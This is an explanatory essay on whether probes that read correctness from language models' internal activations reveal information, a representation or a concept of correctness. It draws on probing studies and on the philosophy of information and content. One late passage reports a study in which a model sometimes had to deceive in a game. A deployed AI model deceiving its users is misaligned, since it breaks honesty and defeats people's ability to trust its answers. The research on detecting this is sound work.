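# Whether an Internal Representation That Tracks Correctness Counts as a Concept

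## What the dispute is about

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turn text into long lists of numbers before they produce any words. These numbers often differ between a model's correct and incorrect answers, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them alone whether an answer is correct. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about what a successful probe detects. It may be only a correlation, a representation of correctness, or even a concept of correctness, the kind a person has when they understand what it is to get something wrong.

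In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The full correct answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers. The researchers then ran the question through the model with each candidate answer attached, and a probe scored the resulting numbers from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). "BMW" scored 0.024 and "Volvo Buses" 0.465. Both correct answers scored above all four wrong ones. The probe marked the model's most likely answer as an error, although its score for "Volvo Buses", at below one half, was too low to certify that answer as correct.

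Gekhman and colleagues call what the probe found inside Gemma "hidden knowledge." By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its internals ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than any score computed from its output probabilities. All three models they tested met this definition on about 1,700 questions, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. The definition makes the phenomenon measurable but leaves open what the scores represent, if anything.

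The strength of the evidence is also in dispute. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when a model writes its answers freely, ten simple features of the visible answer text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) removed such shortcuts by balancing their data so that the question and answer alone could not be used to predict the label. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, their best probes still scored the right one higher about 68 to 74 percent of the time on one unfamiliar set of questions, and 57 to 68 percent on another. So these small models do contain a modest correctness signal, meaning a pattern that can be used to predict whether an answer is correct, regardless of whether the model represents correctness.

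### Activations and training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers, with an adjustable number (a weight) on each connection between them. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Every layer then revises these lists. Part of the revision, called attention, mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), attention lets the list for "it" include information about the class. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. Gemma 3 4B, a model Lee studied in *When Language Describes the Impossible* (2026), has 34 layers, and each list has 2,560 numbers. The model uses the final list to compute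 a probability for every possible next token, then adds one token to the text and starts again.

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The target is whatever token comes next, whether the text is from an encyclopedia or a conspiracy forum, so truth matters at this stage only as far as it helps prediction. Later training changes the target. Developers first train the model on examples of good responses, then collect human rankings of its outputs and adjust the weights towards the kind of output that people prefer. Many recent models also go through long training on problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a program can check. In this later training, correctness affects the weights directly, through a rater's opinion or a checker's result. That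 matters to philosophers who hold that what a state is about depends on what its history has shaped it to do.

### Truth, correctness and confidence

People who describe these experiments often move between three properties as if they were one.

Whether a statement is true depends on the facts, but whether an answer is correct also depends on the question. "Volvo Buses makes the B58" is true no matter who writes it or why, even if a model only reads it and hasn't answered anything. "Stockholm is in Sweden" is also true, but it is a wrong answer to the question of who makes the B58. A false statement can also be a correct answer, as when a user asks a model to play a medieval astronomer and it writes that the sun circles the earth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a related separation inside models, where the direction in the activations that marks what people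 of a past era believed is nearly perpendicular to the direction for truth.

Confidence is a relation between the model and its own output. One can measure it by the probability the model assigns to an answer or by asking the model to state it in words, and neither measurement involves the world that the answer describes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction. An answer free of factual error has to match the external world, while an honest expression of uncertainty has to match the model's internal state. An answer can therefore be confident and wrong, as "BMW" was with a confidence of 0.761, or correct without confidence, as a lucky guess is.

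If the training text repeats a popular misconception as often as a fact, and in the same tone, a model may process the two in the same way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a model must encode a decision to refuse, because its own computation produces the refusal, but need not represent correctness, which is a relation between its output and the world.

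Still, models are more often right when they are confident, so a probe for one property will partly pick up the other. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3 percent of the raw probe signal on average across 14 models. Some signal remains after such controls. In a test on questions about company finances, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports correlations of 0.23 to 0.38 between probe score and correctness after linearly removing every confidence measure.

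In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used a model's activations at the last token of the question, before it had produced a word, to predict whether its answer would be correct. A probe trained on trivia also worked on questions about cities and birth years, but not on mathematical word problems. When models replied "I don't know", that reply correlated strongly with the probe's score. Since there is no answer yet when the activations are taken, the probe seems to measure something more like the model's chance of getting that kind of question right, which is perhaps closer to confidence than to correctness.

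### Four claims about the signal

Suppose the signal does concern correctness. There are still four different things one might say about it, and the literature does not always keep them apart:

1. The activations carry information about correctness.
2. The activations represent correctness.
3. The activations belong to an internal model.
4. The system has a concept of correctness.

A thermometer carries information because the height of its column varies with the temperature, and anyone who knows the scale can read one from the other. But nothing in the thermometer depends on that reading. If sunlight on the bulb makes the column rise, the liquid has expanded as it should, and only the person who wanted the air temperature has made a mistake. A probe reads a model roughly as that person reads the thermometer. It is not part of the model, and its success shows that the information is there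 for an outside observer to read.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that machine learning researchers use "representation" for any internal encoding a model can operate on, while in the philosophy of mind a state must do more than vary with some feature of the world to represent it. A honeybee's dance meets the stricter standard. A returning forager runs across the comb at an angle that corresponds to the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the length of the run corresponds to the distance. Other bees use this information to find the food, and would fly somewhere else if the dance were different. Because the dance's function is to get bees to food, a dance that sends them to an empty field is wrong, in a way that a column of mercury never is. Millière and Buckner call the two basic requirements the information condition, that the state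 reliably carries the information, and the use condition, that the system's later processing depends on it. A representation must also be capable of being wrong, which most theories explain by the state's function.

The dance also illustrates how an internal model is structured. Neighbouring angles stand for neighbouring directions and longer runs for longer distances, so relations among dances mirror relations among places, and the bees' success depends on the match. The dance is public, but an animal could carry a similar structure in its head. A single on-off signal for "wrong" has no parts with which to mirror anything. This is why an internal model is not simply a more advanced representation. An animal might represent danger with one undifferentiated alarm and have no model of its surroundings. A language model might contain a detailed map of buses, engines and their makers that does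 not include correctness.

A schoolchild marking sums puts a cross beside "7 + 5 = 11". Her marks carry information that her classmates act on, as a bee's dance does for other bees. But she can also apply the word "wrong" to a misspelling, a street map or the answer key, and she can wonder whether her own cross was a mistake and accept it when the teacher shows her that it was. No bee dances to report that another bee's dance was mistaken. Suppose a second child has no idea what addition is and crosses out whatever differs from the key. The two children produce identical marks on this worksheet, so we could not tell which of them has the concept from their accuracy at sorting right from wrong answers, which is what a probe experiment measures.

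Lee drew a similar conclusion from experiments on contradiction. A probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, against 0.54 for a baseline that only counted tokens. Yet the model labelled 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including half of the plain contradictions. Lee argues that whether the structure should be called a "concept" depends on whether it extends to new systems of rules, holds up across domains and models, and helps cause the model's judgements.

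### Aboutness and concepts

The dispute over representation raises an older problem about intentionality, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines as aboutness. For example, a thought about a piano picks out a piano. The term does not refer specifically to intending to act. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874. He noticed that intentionality is an odd relation because a person can think about something that doesn't exist, such as a fictional detective, but can't kick a ball that doesn't exist. He also held that all mental states, and only mental states, have intentionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains. If he was right, a machine would have a mind if its states were about anything in their own right, and not just because people read them that way. Many later philosophers have tried to explain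 aboutness by causes and functions that need not be mental. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* quotes Jerry Fodor's summary of their hope: "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else". Correctness complicates the problem, because thinking of an answer as wrong means thinking about something that is itself about something.

Philosophers disagree as much about concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main accounts. Most cognitive scientists, and Fodor among philosophers, take concepts to be mental particulars, word-like items in the head that combine into thoughts and cause further thoughts. This account explains how people can think an unlimited number of new things. It also makes the question about the correctness signal fairly direct, because the signal would have to be such an item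 to count as a concept. Not every internal category would qualify. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that they can do so without any representation of /r/ that could figure in deliberate thought. A correctness signal could likewise be useful in processing but unavailable for thought.

On another account, a concept is an ability. Having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued that an item in the mind does not explain this ability, because the item needs interpreting as much as a word does. Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer also supports this account. One can rightly describe the program as thinking it should bring its queen out early, though its code contains no representation with that content. Critics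 reply that an ability needs an explanation, and that the best explanation will involve internal representations.

Christopher Peacocke and others hold instead that concepts are abstract senses, or ways of thinking about a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man under two different senses, which is why it can be news to someone that Orwell was Blair. Senses are not located in anyone's head, so on this account no activation could be a concept, though having a certain activation might be what it is for a given system to grasp one. The standard worry about this view is what "grasping" a sense amounts to.

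### The main answers

Most of the writers in this debate have discussed belief or representation in general, so applying their views to correctness takes some extrapolation. Those who follow the linguist Emily Bender think it is a category error to say that a language model has beliefs, and would presumably say the same about concepts. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that popular probes have not yet found even a general representation of truth, because probes that they trained on plain statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Simon Goldstein and Levinstein think that models do have robust internal representations, but leave open whether any of these are beliefs. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière hold that training on human preferences can give internal states the function of representing the world. David Chalmers proposes looking for "generalized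 propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires without all the features these have in people. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell went further in an early probing paper and described their aim as extracting the model's "internal belief", a phrase that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites as an invitation to philosophers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would attribute beliefs and intentions to models on the basis of their conversation, without examining their internals. For anyone who takes concepts to be abilities, no internal representation is a concept, whatever it tracks, although one may help to explain how a system comes to have the ability.

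## How correctness is read out of a model's activations

The most common kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a score. Programming tasks are convenient for testing such a probe because a computer can mark the answers. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming tasks to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, and ran each program it wrote against the task's unit tests, short automatic checks of what a program does. The model passed 40.1 percent of the tasks on its first attempts. Di Cicco then asked whether a probe could predict which tasks the model would pass before it wrote any code.

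### Fitting and testing a linear probe

Di Cicco ran each task's prompt through the model once and kept the activation at the last prompt token, a list of 2,560 numbers called h. Each h got the label 1 if the program went on to pass its tests and 0 if it failed. The probe turns h into a probability p that the program will pass:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of 2,560 weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. Adding the constant b gives a total, z, which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88 and −2 becomes about 0.12. If activations had only two numbers, with w = (0.5, −1) and b = −0.5, the activation (2, −1) would give a total of 1.5 and a probability of about 0.82.

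An algorithm adjusts w and b in small steps to minimize a total penalty. Each program that passed adds −log p to the total and each that failed adds −log(1 − p), so a confident mistake adds far more than a hesitant one. The weights w define a direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and the probe measures only how far each activation lies along it. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a simpler method. Their direction is the difference between the average activation for questions the model got right and the average for questions it got wrong. This worked well with about 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 questions worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

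A linear probe has to be tested on tasks that weren't used to fit it, because a good fit to the training tasks shows nothing by itself. Di Cicco trained on about 355 tasks at a time, and a probe with 2,560 weights can nearly always separate 355 activations perfectly, even if the labels are random. Di Cicco therefore held back a fifth of the tasks for testing and repeated the procedure with 50 random divisions. Di Cicco also chose the layer using only the training tasks, since picking the layer with the best test score would have inflated the result.

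Researchers usually report the test result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair wrongly. Plain accuracy can mislead when one outcome is rare. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines whether activations copied from a run with step-by-step reasoning can make a run without it answer correctly. For one model, only 17 percent of the copied activations produced the right answer. A classifier that always predicted failure would have been 83 percent accurate, but its AUC would have been 0.5.

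Di Cicco's probe reached an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, presumably because longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and more flexible classifiers using only length did no better. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco predicted each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length and subtracted the prediction. The probe still reached 0.842. But Di Cicco did not control for other signs of a hard task, such as the benchmark's own labels of easy, medium and hard. Di Cicco also cut programs off at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which programs would be too long to finish.

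The method came to prominence with work on true and false statements. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) fitted a probe without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question, such as "Is 22+59=237?", into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. They then looked for weights that made the two statements' probabilities add up to 1 without both being 0.5. The probes answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own outputs. Consistency under negation doesn't determine which end of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment scored better. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels. They trained probes on sentences about five topics, tested them on a sixth, and got 71 to 83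 percent right depending on the model. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out that Levinstein and Herrmann's objection about negations applies to these probes.

### Predicting success before there is an answer

Prompt length is a weak baseline for a probe, and a classifier that reads the question without access to the model's activations is a stronger one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained such a classifier for each of six models, using a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI system. On trivia, which both methods were trained on, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On other subjects the probe usually won. For example, when Mistral 7B had to name the country a city is in, the probe scored 0.880 and the text classifier 0.710. The text classifier may have learned which kinds of trivia the model was bad at, which would help little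 with questions about cities.

The signal that carried over in the activations may be something like familiarity. Among Mistral's correct answers about birth years, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest probe scores, and those about the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith had the lowest. The answer about A. A. Milne also scored high, although it was wrong by ten years.

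In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. For a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe reached 0.84, against 0.64 for a baseline that used the prompt's word counts, with rare words given more weight. In programming the baseline came much closer to the probe, and for one model it did slightly better. They also used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on school students' results. The probes predicted these ratings better than they predicted the models' own success rates, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rates.

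The same study varied how long GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, could reason before answering. Between the lowest and highest settings, the model's success rate in mathematics rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues think that reasoning makes the signal harder to read linearly, since a small neural network used as a probe still reached 0.76. An activation from the end of the prompt may also determine less of the outcome when most of the work is still to come. Even so, the researchers used the probes' predictions to send each problem to a cheaper or more expensive model, and matched their best model's accuracy on one mathematics benchmark at about 70 percent lower cost.

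Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested the role of difficulty more directly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning it passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin gave it logic puzzles and took activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, leaving out cases where it had already stated an answer. The probe scored 0.758, while a baseline using the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words scored 0.515. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin added facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as the number of rules and the depth of the proof. The baseline then scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain not clearly distinguishable from zero.

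Comparing two answers to the same puzzle removes differences in difficulty. Ouro answered each puzzle four times with some randomness, and sometimes it was right in one attempt and wrong in another. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the correct attempt higher 74 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the baseline. So the activations contained information about more than difficulty. But Ouro usually stated its answer sooner in the wrong attempts, and the probe did well mainly in pairs where this happened. The probe may have detected that Ouro was about to answer early, and a simple classifier given the same 48 tokens did just as well.

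| Study | Model and task | Probe AUC | Baseline AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B, programming | 0.881 | 0.657 (prompt length) |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.796 | 0.846 (question text) |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Mistral 7B, cities, trained on trivia | 0.880 | 0.710 (question text) |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 (word counts) |
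| Lugoloobi and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 0.81 | 0.83 (word counts) |
| Kirin | Ouro-RLTT, second set of logic puzzles | 0.683 | 0.681 (puzzle facts and token confidence) |

A probe's advantage depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with, so an AUC of 0.88 against a weak baseline may be less impressive than one of 0.73 against a strong baseline.

### How much a probe reveals

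An AUC measures how well a probe ranks answers. Information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how much uncertainty the probe removes. Suppose a model has answered 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly, and someone applies a probe with a cut-off, so that each answer comes out as "right" or "wrong":

| Probe's label | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
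| "right" | 510 | 100 | 610 |
| "wrong" | 90 | 300 | 390 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The label matches the facts in 81 percent of cases. Shannon's measure of uncertainty is the bit, and a fair coin toss has exactly one bit. Before anyone consults the probe, the uncertainty about whether a given answer is correct is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.971 bits.

Among the 610 answers with the label "right", 510 are correct, a proportion of 0.836. Putting 0.836 and 0.164 into the same formula leaves 0.644 bits. Among the 390 labelled "wrong", 0.231 are correct, which leaves 0.779 bits. Since the two labels occur 61 and 39 percent of the time, the average uncertainty that remains is

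0.61 × 0.644 + 0.39 × 0.779 = 0.697 bits.

The difference, 0.274 bits, is the mutual information between the probe's label and the answer's correctness. A probe that is right four times out of five therefore removes a little over a quarter of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the answer is correct.

The figure also depends on how often the model is right. If the model had answered 900 questions correctly and the probe had made errors at the same rates, the probe would have supplied only 0.11 of 0.47 bits, and 135 of the 210 answers it labeled "wrong" would have been correct. The labels have an AUC of 0.80 in both cases.

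### Dretske's account of information

Mutual information is an average amount, and it doesn't specify what any one signal is informative about. The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to define this in a 1981 book. In his summary of the book, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he says that one can average the amounts of information in news of a stroke and news of a wedding, but not the news itself. Under his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone, where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if its reading makes this certain.

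In the worked example, the label "right" raises the probability of a correct answer to 0.836, so by Dretske's standard the label does not carry the information that the answer is correct. Probably none of the probes described so far would meet that standard.

Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.8 were enough, two "right" labels on unrelated answers, each with a 0.836 probability of being correct, would each carry the information that its answer was correct. Together they would not carry the information that both were, because 0.836 × 0.836 is only about 0.70. Information could also be lost in copying. Under Dretske's xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With any threshold below 1, small errors at each step can add up until the last copy falls below the threshold. Any such threshold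 would also be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not thereby know that it is red, so there seems to be no reason to suppose that they have the information that it is.

The definition also excludes coincidences. Dretske's thermometer carries information about the temperature of his room but not of yours, even if the two are the same, because it would give the same reading whatever yours was. Similarly, a probe's direction may fit one dataset because of some peculiarity of its questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the directions they learned from their smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, and concluded that some captured cues specific to a dataset. Testing on held-out questions from the same dataset would not reveal this, because those questions share the peculiarity.

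Later writers have mostly kept the idea of non-accidental dependence but dropped the requirement of certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, had already objected to requiring a probability of 1. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, argues that almost no signal in perception or behaviour could meet that requirement. A ringing doorbell, for example, does not make a visitor certain, because children sometimes ring and run away. On Scarantino's account, a signal carries information about a state of affairs if it changes that state's probability at all, relative to some background data, however probable the state then is. The label "right" raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.836, which gives log₂(0.836/0.6), or 0.48 bits. The label "wrong" raises the probability of an error from 0.4 to 0.769, or 0.94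 bits, so it is more informative.

Baselines in probe experiments play much the same role as Scarantino's background data. On Kirin's second set of puzzles, activations raised the AUC by 0.153 for someone who knew only how confident the model was in its words, but by about 0.05 for someone who also knew the facts about the puzzle. Both figures can be correct, because how informative an activation is about correctness depends on what the receiver already knows.

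### What decoding cannot establish

If any change in probability is enough, information is very common. The length of Di Cicco's prompts carries information about whether the programs will pass, but nobody would say that a prompt's length represents a program's correctness. This doesn't count against Scarantino's theory, which is about natural information, the kind that smoke carries about fire, and not about representation.

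Mutual information is also symmetric. In the worked example, the label provides 0.274 bits of information about correctness, and correctness provides the same amount about the label. Representation runs in only one direction. A street map represents Paris, for example, but is not represented by it. Something other than correlation must therefore make an activation represent an answer's correctness, rather than the reverse.

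A further difficulty is that a model with fixed weights computes the activation at the end of a prompt entirely from the prompt, so the activation cannot contain any information, in Shannon's sense, about the coming answer's correctness that was missing from the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, met a simple case of this in multiple-choice questions. One set of questions had the form "This object is white. What color is this object?", followed by four colours. Activations at the right option differed from those at the wrong ones, but the difference might only have marked a repeated word, since "white" had just occurred in the question. Wong and colleagues therefore trained probes on school science questions, where repetition is less of a clue. The resulting direction separated the right colours from the wrong ones perfectly, which makes repetition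 a less likely explanation, at least for that direction.

Still, rearranging the information in an input can be an achievement. Whether "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is true depends only on what the sentence says and how the world is, but a reader has to know some geography to work it out. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of classifier on activations from two models given the same sentences. It was right about 71 percent of the time with OPT-6.7b, at the best layer, and about 54 percent with BERT, an older and smaller model. Both models received the same information, but only OPT-6.7b put much of it into a form that the classifier could use. Kirin's results are less favourable to the activations, because a separate language model trained to read the same 48 tokens of reasoning reached 0.770 on the first set of puzzles, compared with 0.758 for the probe.

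The classifier may also compute correctness itself instead of reading it from the activations. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had three hidden layers, enough to compute things that the model had not. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. To measure this risk, they trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an earlier language model called ELMo. For comparison, they made up a control task in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed at this task only by memorising which tag each word received.

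A linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real tags and 71.2 percent of the random tags right, while a probe with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the hidden-layer probe. Because the hidden-layer probe can learn even random tags well, its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

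This is the main reason for preferring linear probes to more powerful ones. A weighted sum can do little computation, and researchers often restrict the probe further. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, for instance, compresses each activation from 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting anything. The worry that the probe computes correctness itself, rather than reading it from the activations, is therefore much weaker for Di Cicco's or Kirin's results than for Azaria and Mitchell's.

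Control tasks also have limits. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that got 74.48 percent of random tags right, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe itself. Each tag depends only on the word's identity, which activations usually contain. Control tasks are also hard to apply to correctness, because a question normally appears only once, so a probe can't memorise its random label and reuse it.

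The nearest equivalent is to shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the training answers. Kirin did this in a related experiment, where probes had to pick the best of several finished answers. Guessing would have succeeded 28 percent of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels succeeded 33 to 42 percent of the time, and Kirin could not explain why. A probe on an early layer beat its own shuffled control by only 6 points in the first loop and by 19 in the last.

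*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as evidence that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This claim is too strong if encoding a property means more than making information about it available. A linear probe could be highly selective and still succeed by relying on prompt length or the fame of the person in the question, if these correlated with correctness in the data.

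A linear probe shows that the information is in a form the model could use, since the model's own units also begin by taking weighted sums. But the probe's score depends only on the labels and the activations at one layer, so it would be the same even if no later layer used the direction the probe found.

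## Which property the signal tracks

Even if a model uses the direction that a probe finds, the direction may track a property other than correctness. Models answer questions about famous people correctly more often than questions about obscure people, so a signal that correlates with correctness will also correlate with familiarity. It will also correlate with how easily the model recalls an answer, the difficulty of the question, common opinion and, in some datasets, the form of the sentence.

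### The disjunction problem

Causal theories of content hold, roughly, that a mental symbol means *dog* because dogs cause it. But a fox seen at a distance in poor light may cause the same symbol, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains. If causes fix content, the symbol could equally mean *dog or fox*, and then the person has not mistaken a fox for a dog. Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, its best-known form in 1984. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the problem can arise without any error. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs, even though they haven't misidentified anything.

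Suppose a pattern appears in a model's activations before most of its correct answers, and also before its wrong answers about celebrities. The pattern may represent correctness and be wrong about celebrities. Or it may represent *correct, or about a celebrity*, in which case it is never wrong. A probe that reads the pattern has the same AUC on either description. The only useful evidence comes from cases where correctness and its rivals come apart:

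| Rival property | A case that separates it from correctness |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | A wrong answer about a famous person |
| Ease of recall | A lucky guess, or an error that comes to mind at once |
| Question difficulty | A right and a wrong answer to the same question |
| Common opinion | A popular misconception |
| Sentence form | A true sentence containing "not" |

Difficulty is the easiest of the rival explanations to address. Kirin and Bhandari et al. both held it constant by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question, and some of the signal remained.

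### Negation

The clearest case involves the word "not". A probe meant to detect whether a sentence is true can easily learn to detect a different property, one that affirmative sentences have when they are true and negated sentences have when they are false.

| Sentence | True? | True if affirmative, false if negated? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | no | no |
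| Paris is not in Australia. | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes |

The two columns match for the affirmative sentences and differ for the negated ones, so affirmative sentences alone, however many there are, can't show which property a probe has found. The contrived property is also less strange than its name suggests. In these examples, a sentence has it when it names a city together with the country that city is in.

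In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on negations. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about other topics correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of affirmative scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 percent of negated ones. Chance is about 50 percent, so these probes were partly reversing true and false on the negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training data, along with 550 negated sentences about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not far beyond it.

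A simple model, which Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed in 2024, shows how this can happen. It writes an activation as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is an average activation, τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_G carries truth whatever the form of the sentence, while t_P carries the contrived property. For affirmative sentences p is always 1, so the two directions only ever occur as the sum t_G + t_P, and a probe that takes the difference between average true and false activations will learn that sum. On a negated sentence the probe's score, relative to the average, is

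τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²).

The probe classifies negated sentences correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, and gets them backwards if t_P is longer. For example, if t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), the probe's direction is (1, 2). True affirmative sentences then score 5 and false ones −5, but true negated sentences score −3 and false ones 3.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on held-out affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers ranked negated sentences well, even though they too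 had been trained only on affirmative ones.

The lengths in the equation change as this result requires. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and after that the general direction explained more. One plausible reading is that the early layers retrieve the link between Paris and France, and later layers combine it with "not".

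This doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. They used an older model, more flexible probes and a different token, any of which might account for the difference. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences usually helps. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's model to both kinds of sentence, about cities and translations, and the general direction reached an AUC of 1 within each kind.

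So for simple facts, at least some models have a direction in their middle layers that is better described as "true" than as "true if affirmative, false if negated". This rules out one alternative description, but many remain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes another with the same structure. When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it will give, so a probe fitted only to truthful contexts may track either. In a game where the model sometimes had to deceive, such probes picked out the true answer at middle layers and inverted at later ones. They may have inverted only because they had been tracking the model's output, although the result looks like a loss of truth from the activations.

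### Why more data cannot remove every rival

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might find instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can rule out some of these by choosing sentences carefully. But labellers have to know that a sentence is true to label it as true, so they exclude disputed and unsettled claims. In any dataset that people label from their own knowledge, *true* and *true and known to the labellers* therefore apply to the same sentences, just as the two properties in the negation case apply to the same affirmative sentences.

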